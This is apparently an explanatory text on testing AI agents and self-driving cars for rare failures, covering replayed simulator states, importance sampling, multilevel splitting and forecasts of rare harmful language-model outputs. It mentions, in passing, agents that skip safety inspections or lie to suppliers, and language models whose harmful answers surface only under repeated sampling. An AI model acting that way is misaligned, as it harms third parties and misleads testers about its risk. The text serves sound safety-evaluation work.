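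The tester should also check the restored state against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulator whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state and repeated the original actions. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. The snapshots had left out the random generator's position in its sequence, and saving it fixed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, so comparing them would never have revealed the fault. Once the restored state passes this check, the tester can give each continuation fresh random numbers.

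### Who plays on

The value of a move depends on who makes the later moves. In the table above, the agent itself made the decisions after day 40. Suppose it often forgets about stock in storage, so part of a bulk order goes unsold. A better manager might average $9,500 after the bulk order and $9,300 after the $1,000 order. The bulk order is then the best choice for the better manager but a $400 mistake for the agent.

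A developer who wants to know what an agent should have done, given its habits, should let that agent make the later decisions too. A tester comparing several agents should use one reference policy for all the later decisions, so that an early decision isn't scored lower because of mistakes the same agent tends to make later. The reference policy shouldn't be one of the agents being compared, or the scores will favour that agent's style, as they did when a version of GNU Backgammon graded its own match.

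The reference policy doesn't have to be very strong. In Tesauro and Galperin's experiment, playing positions out with a beginner-level player was enough to choose moves almost as well as TD-Gammon. A simple rule-based shop manager would also take little compute and would add no sampling noise. But a fixed rule may never use an opportunity that a decision created, such as a new supplier's credit line, and the replays would then show no benefit from that decision.

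### Facts the agent couldn't see

Both backgammon players see the whole board, so restoring the position gives neither of them extra information. A business simulator contains hidden facts, so continuing from its true state would mean judging the agent's decision by facts it couldn't see. If the simulator fixed a supplier's bankruptcy at the start of the year, the supplier goes bankrupt in every continuation, and an agent that refused a bulk order from it for no good reason appears to have decided well.

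The tester therefore has to redraw future events for each continuation, and also any present facts that the agent didn't know. The redrawn facts should follow the probabilities implied by what the agent had seen. Suppose 20% of suppliers are frauds. Frauds quote a very low price 60% of the time, and honest suppliers do so 15% of the time. After a very low quote, the probability of fraud is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%

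So the supplier should be a fraud in half of the continuations, whatever it was in the original run. To keep the comparison precise, the tester can use the same redrawn facts for both orders in each pair.

In principle, a tester could handle all hidden facts at once by generating many random worlds and keeping those that match the agent's log, but after 40 days of sales, almost none will match exactly. A practical compromise is to redraw only the facts that matter most to the decision, such as the supplier's honesty, and check that the new values don't contradict anything in the agent's messages.

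*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) grades actions without using the simulator's hidden state. One model predicts what the agent would see after each possible action, and another estimates the chance of success from there, using only the kind of information in the agent's prompt. The grades can't leak hidden facts, but their accuracy depends on both models.

### Branching studies of language-model agents

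Several studies in 2026 restarted language-model agents from the middle of a run. Many used coding agents, because a tester can copy the files and automatic tests show whether a repair works.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tried to find the step at which a failing agent lost its chance of success. They took 47 failed runs by a Qwen model on software repairs that it sometimes completed. They restarted the agent at least 8 times from each selected step in a run, and up to 32 times from steps around the largest drop in its success rate. They ran 15,576 continuations in total, an average of 331 per failed run. They could use only runs whose recorded commands produced the same results when repeated, which was true of 74% of those they tried.

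Even with this many continuations, the procedure rarely identified a single decisive step. With 32 continuations, the standard error of a success rate is about 0.08, so the standard error of the difference between two neighbouring steps is about 0.11. In simulated repeats, the procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss.

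Shen and colleagues also asked AI judges to read the runs and mark the first mistake. At 64 of the 95 marked steps they tested, the agent's success rate didn't fall. The tests could have missed a small harm at some of those steps, because they used as few as 16 continuations on each side. But the result is still a strong reason to replay a step before accepting a judge's claim that it was the decisive mistake.

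The measured success rates were still useful for deciding when to restart a run. In each of 30 runs, the researchers picked the first point where restarting looked clearly better than continuing. Actual restarts, given only the number of steps remaining, succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

These values apply only to one agent and one step limit. With a weaker Qwen model, 58% of continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers gave ten of its runs the full number of steps after each restart, the decisive step moved later in all ten, so part of the apparent loss had come from later restarts having fewer steps left.

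*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replays to grade models that diagnose other agents' failures. Its simulator represents the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds and correct stock records. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and replaces one action. The original agent then continues from there five times. The diagnosing model's score is the agent's success rate in those continuations minus its success rate in five continuations from the same point with the original action.

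That subtraction matters because a restarted agent also makes its later decisions afresh. Mahale shows what happens without it, using a four-step example in which one step has no connection to the result. In a run that scored 1, redrawing the irrelevant step and everything after it gives an average score of 0.5, and so does redrawing the step that mattered. Both steps therefore seem to be worth half a point if the tester compares these averages with the original score. If the tester instead compares them with replays of the original action, the irrelevant step has an effect of zero and the important one has an effect of 0.45.

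Grok 4.7, the best of 13 diagnosing models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failed runs, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Five continuations are also too few to judge a single repair, because the estimated success rate has a standard error of 22 points if the true rate is 50%.

The diagnosing models knew the run had failed and could use facts the agent hadn't yet seen. A second test removed this advantage by showing a supervising model only the run so far and letting it intervene once, before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best at diagnosing failures afterwards, but it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs when it had to prevent the failures. Hindsight probably explains part of the gap, although the supervisor also had fewer places to intervene and lost 5 points for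 each intervention.

In training, the estimates can be much noisier, because errors average out over many runs. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent by branching at up to four decisions per run, with one alternative continuation at each. If both branches succeed 40% of the time, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of 0.69, so one pair gives almost no information about a single decision. But over 24,000 training runs, the method raised the agent's success rate to 41.7%. It used 321 hours of processor time, compared with 188 for ordinary training on the same number of runs. Ordinary training reached 36.7% when it ran for as long as the branching method.

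## Driving simulation: finding crashes that ordinary runs almost never reach

A tester can replay only the situations that some run has reached, and the worst ones may never come up. Suppose a shop agent skips the yearly wiring inspection. This saves $500 a year but leaves a 1% chance each year of a fire that costs $200,000, so on average it loses 0.01 × $200,000 − $500 = $1,500 a year. But five one-year runs have a 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% chance of containing no fire, and the agent will then look $500 a year better than one that pays for the inspection.

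The fire is a rare branch, a course of events so unlikely that few or no test runs enter it. A tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

More runs won't help if the simulator records every bankruptcy as $0. Suppose the careful agent ends each year with $10,000. The agent that skips the inspection ends with $10,500, or with $0 after a fire, for an average of $10,395. The rest of the loss falls on the landlord and the neighbours and isn't scored, so skipping the inspection scores higher on average however long the test runs. The tester has to record the whole loss, including the part the shop can't pay.

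### What a clean record proves

If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When *n* is large, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the limit is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
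| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Five clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. The shortcut pays only if the yearly chance of fire is below $500/$200,000 = 0.25%, so justifying it would take about 1,200 simulated years without a fire. Simulating that many years would cost about $125,000 at $104 per year, the price of running GPT-6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2.

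In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

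That is the best case. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would fail the test about one time in four. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Crashes of all kinds are much more common, at 190 reported per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving about 1.6 million miles without a crash.

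The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Developers update their software far more often than once in 12.5 years, and strictly speaking, each update restarts the count.

### Making the danger more common

In a simulator, the tester can make dangerous events happen more often and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the normal probability of a course of events *x*, q(x) its probability in the altered test, and f(x) the resulting score. The tester multiplies each score by the weight p(x)/q(x), which gives an average of

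Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) × f(x)

The right-hand side is the average score in the unaltered world. The only condition is that q(x) is not zero for any course of events that contributes to the average.

Suppose the tester raises the chance of a fire in the shop from 1% to 50%. A run with a fire gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a run without one gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The shortcut's effect is −$199,500 in a year with a fire and +$500 in a year without one. Weighting changes these to −$3,990 and +$990. Half the runs have a fire, so the weighted average is −$1,500, the same as with the original 1% chance. The standard deviation of one run falls from $19,900 to $2,490, so the tester needs 25 runs instead of about 1,600 to get a standard error of $500.

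In this example the tester could have worked out the −$1,500 by hand. Importance sampling is useful when the tester knows how often the triggering event happens but not how the agent will respond. For instance, a driving simulator can make the car ahead brake hard at a realistic rate, but nobody knows whether the car under test will stop in time.

### Why long runs defeat it

When the tester changes the odds at many steps, the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step, and the product can get out of hand. Suppose a supplier fails to deliver on 1% of days, and the tester raises this to 6.5%. At each step the weights still average 1, but their average square is

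0.01²/0.065 + 0.99²/0.935 ≈ 1.05

If the days are independent, the average square over a year is about 1.05³⁶⁵, more than 50 million. Dividing the number of altered runs by this figure gives a rough estimate of how many ordinary runs they are worth, so a million altered years would be worth less than one ordinary year.

The weights still average 1, but almost all of that average comes from runs too rare for the tester ever to see. In a typical altered year, the supplier misses about 24 days instead of 3 or 4, and the year gets a weight of about one hundred-billionth. The tester will therefore nearly always get an estimate close to zero, which in a safety test looks like evidence that the system is safe.

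The remedy is to change the odds only at the few moments when they matter. If the tester alters ten days instead of 365, the average square is only 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.6. This requires a person or program to identify which ten days matter.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting needs no weights. The tester defines increasingly dangerous stages on the way to a failure and estimates the chance of getting from each one to the next. For a car crash, the stages could be a gap to the nearest vehicle of less than 20 metres, then 10, 5, 2 and 0.5 metres, and finally contact. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, and one in ten gets from each stage to the next, the chance of a crash is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

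The tester starts with 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the first stage. The simulator saves the state of each of these runs when it arrives, then starts ten new runs from each saved state with fresh random numbers. About 100 of the new runs reach the second stage, and so on. Multiplying the six measured fractions gives an estimate of the probability of a crash.

A fraction *p* measured with *N* runs has a relative variance (its variance divided by p²) of (1 − p)/(N × p). With 1,000 runs per stage and p = 0.1, this is 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. When independent fractions are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add, so six stages give 0.054 and a relative error of √0.054 ≈ 23%. For the same precision, ordinary testing would need 1/(0.054 × 10⁻⁶), or roughly 18 million, complete runs, while splitting needs 6,000 partial ones. The true error will be somewhat larger than 23%,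 because many runs in the last stage descend from the same few early runs and share their history.

Splitting suits language-model agents partly because the tester doesn't need to know any probabilities. The tester only needs to save and restart the simulation together with the agent's memory, as in the replay studies. Restarting also lets the agent's own sampling vary.

However, it needs a measure of danger that rises before the failure happens. A shop on its way to bankruptcy usually passes through ever lower cash balances, and these make natural stages. The fire in the uninspected shop gives no such warning, and neither did the garbled command with which Kimi K2.5 staked 98% of its bankroll in KellyBench. (Researchers have also tried extrapolating from the most extreme results that ordinary tests do reach, particularly for language models.)

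### Dangerous drivers at chosen moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to simulated traffic. The simulated drivers normally behave like drivers recorded in Michigan. Ten times a second, each one chooses one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking, or a lane change to the left or right. During a test, a program picks the driver best placed to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that this driver makes a dangerous move. All the others drive normally. At most steps, the probabilities therefore stay the same as in normal driving and the weight of the run doesn't change, which avoids the problem with long runs.

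This network is hard to train because nearly all the training data comes from uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues discarded the steps where no driver's choice could much affect the chance of a crash and trained only on the rest. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the steps. The training signal also penalised crashes that had large weights, because large weights make the final estimate noisy.

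On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary runs of 400 metres. In the altered traffic, it crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times as often. After weighting, the crash rates from ordinary and altered traffic agreed within the precision of the test, both overall and for each type of crash.

The target was a 90% confidence interval of ±30%. Ordinary testing needs (1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30 crashes for that, which takes 190 million runs. The altered traffic needed 91,000 runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in the crash rate because the crashes have unequal weights, and some contribute almost nothing to the estimate. At the altered crash rate, 91,000 runs contain about 290 crashes, so about 290 weighted crashes give the same precision as 30 ordinary ones.

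For trips of 25 kilometres, about the length of an American commute, the method reduced the number of test runs by a factor of 940. The highest factor in the paper, about 100,000, comes from tests of a real car reacting to virtual traffic on two test tracks, which took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. But Feng and colleagues used simplified models of the other drivers to keep the track tests short, so this figure isn't comparable with the simulation results. All these factors count test runs and leave out the training of the network, which ran on 500 processor cores.

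Several of the same researchers have since built a fuller version, a simulated town where drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). They adjusted how often drivers made such errors until the simulated mix of crashes resembled the real one. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan.

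*Part II* tested Autoware, a free self-driving system, for about 3,500 laps of the town and estimated that it crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as a human driver. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same simulator, put the rate at 4.16 per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio fell mostly because *Part II* uses a higher crash rate for human drivers. Both papers report 936 hours of testing, so the newer estimate may partly reuse the older runs.

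Measuring the crash rate of a car that crashes every 330 miles doesn't really require a method for rare events, because about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce the 30 crashes needed for a ±30% interval. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 10 million miles. We can learn little from the Autoware result about how well the new version would do at that lower crash rate.

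The laps were more useful for finding faults that nobody had thought to test for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path and then got stuck, but only if the two vehicles were in particular positions. Its developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because it ignored traffic lights when predicting how other drivers would move.

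### Learning from weaker agents

Both Michigan methods depend on a measure of how close traffic is to a crash, but often the tester knows only whether a run failed. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study, dealt with this by learning from agents that fail more often.

An agent in training fails many times before it becomes reliable. Uesato and colleagues used these earlier failures to train a neural network that predicts a given version of the agent's chance of failure from the starting conditions of a run. They tried this on two tasks. In one, the agent drives a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, it tries to keep a simulated human body upright from a random starting pose and fails if the body falls.

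To find a failure quickly, the tester generates many starting conditions and runs the agent on the one the network rates most dangerous. To estimate the failure rate, the tester instead samples each start *x* with a chosen probability q(x) and weights the result to correct for that choice. If *x* has normal probability p(x) and failure probability f(x), the noise in the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)² × f(x)/q(x). This is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), so the tester should favour dangerous starts, but less strongly than in proportion to f(x). The method changes only the start, so each run has a single weight, however long it lasts.

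| Task | Runs, ordinary testing | Runs, with the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, standing | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two rows, the goal was a 95% chance of estimating the true rate to within a factor of three. The predictor saves much less when estimating the failure rate than when finding a failure, because a search needs only one fall, while an estimate has to sample every way of falling. The savings are also smaller in hours than in runs. Finding one fall took 77 hours with random tests and 6 minutes with the predictor, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the search was 61 times as fast overall.

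Uesato and colleagues also used the two methods to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the standing agent. After 500,000 ordinary runs, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the tester could only pick among those at random. With the predictor, the tester quickly found the weaker versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable. Ranking policies by their number of disasters has the same weakness in a simulated business, because most will tie at zero.

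A simpler approach is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training. This often worked well, but it found no failures for one standing agent that still fell from other starting poses. Agents can learn to handle the cases they failed on without learning to handle similar ones. Rerunning past failures can therefore catch old mistakes but can't show that an agent is safe.

### Rare choices by a language model

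These driving tests change the starting conditions or how the surrounding world behaves. But a language-model agent can cause a disaster under ordinary conditions if it samples an unlikely sequence of words, such as a command that deletes a database. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends importance sampling to this kind of risk.

They train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while penalising it for differing too much from the original. They then sample text from the copy and weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Each model gives its probability directly. The training doesn't need any examples of the event, only a measure that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, such as the probability of the delete command.

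Yang and colleagues checked their estimates on rare events whose true probability they could calculate separately, mostly the appearance of a particular word or word fragment (a token) in a short text. For the rarest events, with probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. With only 128 samples from the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. This is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not to rank two similar agents.

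The longest texts had 50 tokens, while a year of Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages. Each token multiplies the weight by its own factor, so the problem with long runs applies here too. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can use it only on models whose parameters are public.

### Failures the guide overlooks

All these methods rely on some guide to which situations are dangerous. If the guide is poor, almost every test can underestimate the crash risk, even though the average over all possible tests remains unbiased.

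Suppose an agent can fail in two ways, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The guide makes A 1,000 times as frequent, but it wrongly rates the situations that lead to B as safe and makes B ten times rarer. In 1,000 altered runs, A occurs about 100 times, and there is a 99% chance that B never occurs. The tester then reports a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of only 10% of that estimate, although the true rate is twice as high. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single case of B gets a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate up to about 1 in 100. The average over all possible tests is correct, but the tester sees the result of only one.

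Feng and colleagues ran into this problem during training. When the network learned only from traffic it controlled, it could avoid crashes that would have made its estimate noisy, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging rule. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a sample can look stable even when the sample misses a whole group of paths to the event. Uesato and colleagues' predictor may miss a reliable agent's failures if its weaker predecessors never failed in the same ways.

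The program that Liu and colleagues use to pick out dangerous drivers has a similar weakness. It has no access to the internal workings of the car under test, so it estimates the chance of a crash from how a human driver would react. If the car has trouble in a situation that people find easy, nothing in the program makes it create that situation more often.

A tester can limit this problem by running some of the tests with natural odds. If a tenth of all runs are unaltered, no weight can exceed 10, so one overlooked failure can't dominate the estimate. But the evidence about failures that the guide doesn't recognise comes mainly from those unaltered runs, and the 3/n limit applies to them. After a hundred unaltered runs without a failure, an unrecognised failure could still have a probability of 3%.

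Some methods search for failures without estimating how likely they are. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), such searches usually cover only a limited part of the ways a system can fail. It is also easy to mistake their results for real-world crash rates. In a separate set of trials, Liu and colleagues had pedestrians step into the road away from a crosswalk, and Autoware hit them in 79% of cases. The researchers chose the cases to cover several levels of difficulty, with extra cases at the hardest level, so the result doesn't show how often Autoware would hit such pedestrians in a real town. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out more generally that any deliberately altered mix of tests needs a correction before it can represent normal driving.

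A developer can fix a fault without knowing its probability, but an owner choosing between two agents needs to know how likely each fault is, because an agent with ten known faults may be safer than one with two if the ten almost never arise.

### Events the simulator can't produce

Importance sampling multiplies the frequency of events that the simulator can already produce, so an event with zero probability in the simulator still never occurs.

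The simulator in Feng and colleagues' study contains moving vehicles and roads of various shapes. The researchers acknowledge that it leaves out the weather and temporary changes such as roadworks, so no amount of driving in it would show how a car handles a closed lane. In the later study, Liu and colleagues told Autoware exactly where every vehicle and pedestrian was instead of making it work this out from camera images. Their test could therefore reveal bad decisions, but not failures to detect a vehicle or pedestrian.

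In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly had trouble with this kind of situation. On 18 May, seven of them drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco, after similar incidents in April. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall filing, quoted by Jacobs in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given priority to avoiding other hazards. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars drove into another construction zone on 5 November, and that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways six days later. Waymo says the freeway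 construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

None of these accounts describes what Waymo's simulator can produce, so we can't conclude from them that it lacked construction zones. Construction zones were not new to the company, which told FOX Business, in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, that its cars pass through them more than 10,000 times a day. The simulator may have lacked the particular arrangements of cones and signs that caused trouble, or made them too easy to recognise. The developers may also have tested the July fix on too few variations.

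The incidents are better evidence about how to count independent tests. Seven cars with the same software entered closed lanes on the same day, and three did so together in November. Cars that meet the same closure are not independent tests, just as trades on the same day were not independent in rta-bench-1. Safe passages are not independent either. If 500 cars pass one set of cones safely, the tester learns little about how they would handle the next set, so 10,000 safe passages a day count as far fewer than 10,000 runs in the 3/n formula.

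Liu and colleagues match their simulator to real crash statistics, which is a good check but may not reveal this kind of gap, because the statistics describe the situations in which people crash. If people rarely crash at lane closures, a simulator could omit lane closures and still reproduce the human crash rate almost perfectly, even though a self-driving car might handle them worse than anything the simulator contains.

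Testers can improve a simulator by building it around real accidents. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a program that looks up recorded crashes resembling the current traffic and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. Testers of business agents could also use records of real frauds, lawsuits and bankruptcies. If a simulated shop has no courts, an agent that lies to its suppliers will never face a lawsuit, no matter which odds the tester changes.

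A tester can also try to recreate real incidents in the simulator. If the simulator can't reproduce one, the tester has found a gap and can fill it, but only after the incident has happened to someone.

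## Language models: forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A language model with millions of users will receive requests that nobody tried in testing, and a few of these may be far more likely than the rest to produce a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how risky the worst of these requests will be. They measure how close the model comes to failing on each of a few hundred test requests, then extrapolate from those where it comes closest. This differs from importance sampling, which makes failures more common.

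### The risk behind a safe answer

A language model samples its answers, so a request that gets a harmless answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the unwanted behaviour on a given request its elicitation probability. Two requests can have very different elicitation probabilities even if the model answered both safely in the test.

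*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking one answer per request can miss harmful answers. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

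Sampling thousands of answers per request takes a lot of compute, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues instead chose one specific unwanted answer in advance and calculated its probability. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the chosen answer gives the probability of the whole answer, even if the model has never produced it. This method leaves out answers that give the same information in other words, so it underestimates the risk.

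### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models both fail on 1 request in 10,000 on average. The first has an elicitation probability of 0.01% on every request. The second has a probability of 10% on 1 request in 1,000 and zero on the rest, which gives the same average (0.001 × 10% = 0.01%).

| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Chance of any failure in 10,000 random requests, asked once each | 63% | 63% |
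| Failure rate on the worst request | 0.01% | 10% |
| Repeats of the worst request for a 90% chance of failure | about 23,000 | 22 |

A test that sends each random request once and counts the failures can't distinguish these models. The difference matters when an attacker repeats a request, or when a company's agent does the same job every morning. If that job is one of the uneven model's bad requests, the agent will fail about once every ten days.

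*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found real failures concentrated in certain regions of the input space, so the uneven model seems the more realistic of the two.

It is also harder to forecast. A test of 100 requests has a 90% chance of including none of the bad requests. Every elicitation probability in the test is then zero, so the tester has nothing to extrapolate from. The method of Jones and colleagues works only if risk rises gradually from ordinary requests to the worst ones.

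### Extending the line

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* reaches, which is roughly the worst a tester should expect among *n* requests. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as *p* rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

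ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit *a* (which is negative) and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S = 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives the scaling relation

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(1/a)

where C = e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore divides the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, and one request in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 between the one-in-100 level and the one-in-1,000 level, so the forecast halves it again for each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

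| Requests | Elicitation probability of the worst | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |

The tester would probably have seen no failures in the test, but should expect a deployment of 100,000 requests to include one that fails about one time in ten. This forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the failure probability of the riskiest test request had been 10⁻⁶, the exponents would be 8, 6, 4.5 and 3.4, and the forecast for 100,000 requests would drop to about 1 in 2,400. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

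The theory doesn't guarantee the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues argue for it partly by analogy with how a model's training loss falls as computing power grows, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the results for much larger sets, such as the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The next table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

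| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any failure, with one answer per request | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten means missing by a factor of about 50. Most forecasts for the worst request were closer than that, with 72% within a factor of ten. The other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average, and a tester can't know in advance which forecasts these will be.

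The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the bell curve's were too low in 72%. The line's lower rate is an advantage in a safety test, because a developer who underestimates a risk may release a model that should have stayed in testing.

The method also worked with a less artificial measure of failure. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the dangerous information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

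These deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of requests. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion covers six powers of ten, twice as many as they tested, so the error from any bend in the line would build up over twice the distance.

### Requests of a kind the test never included

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies where the forecast errors come from. Some of the error is noise that affects every model. The top score in a small test is on average rarer than the method assumes, which tends to make forecasts too high and may explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated only a third of the time. The true curve also bends away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low.

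The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test happened to miss. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

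They propose training the model until its worst cases fall on the line, rather than changing the forecasting method. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. However, a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one training run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a risk score.

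### Other estimates of very small probabilities

Jones and colleagues built on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that ARC aimed to estimate the chance of a disaster without having to find an input that causes one, because nobody can search every possible input.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested this idea on tiny models with one to four layers. They fed the models random text and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. They checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion ordinary samples.

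One of the paper's methods estimates how often a model would produce a rare token without searching for an input that triggers it. The method splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the tester counts how many would produce the token. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

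Importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero when it can't find a triggering input. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) made such zeros less common by applying multilevel splitting to the models' internal states. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, their method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Testers therefore have to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

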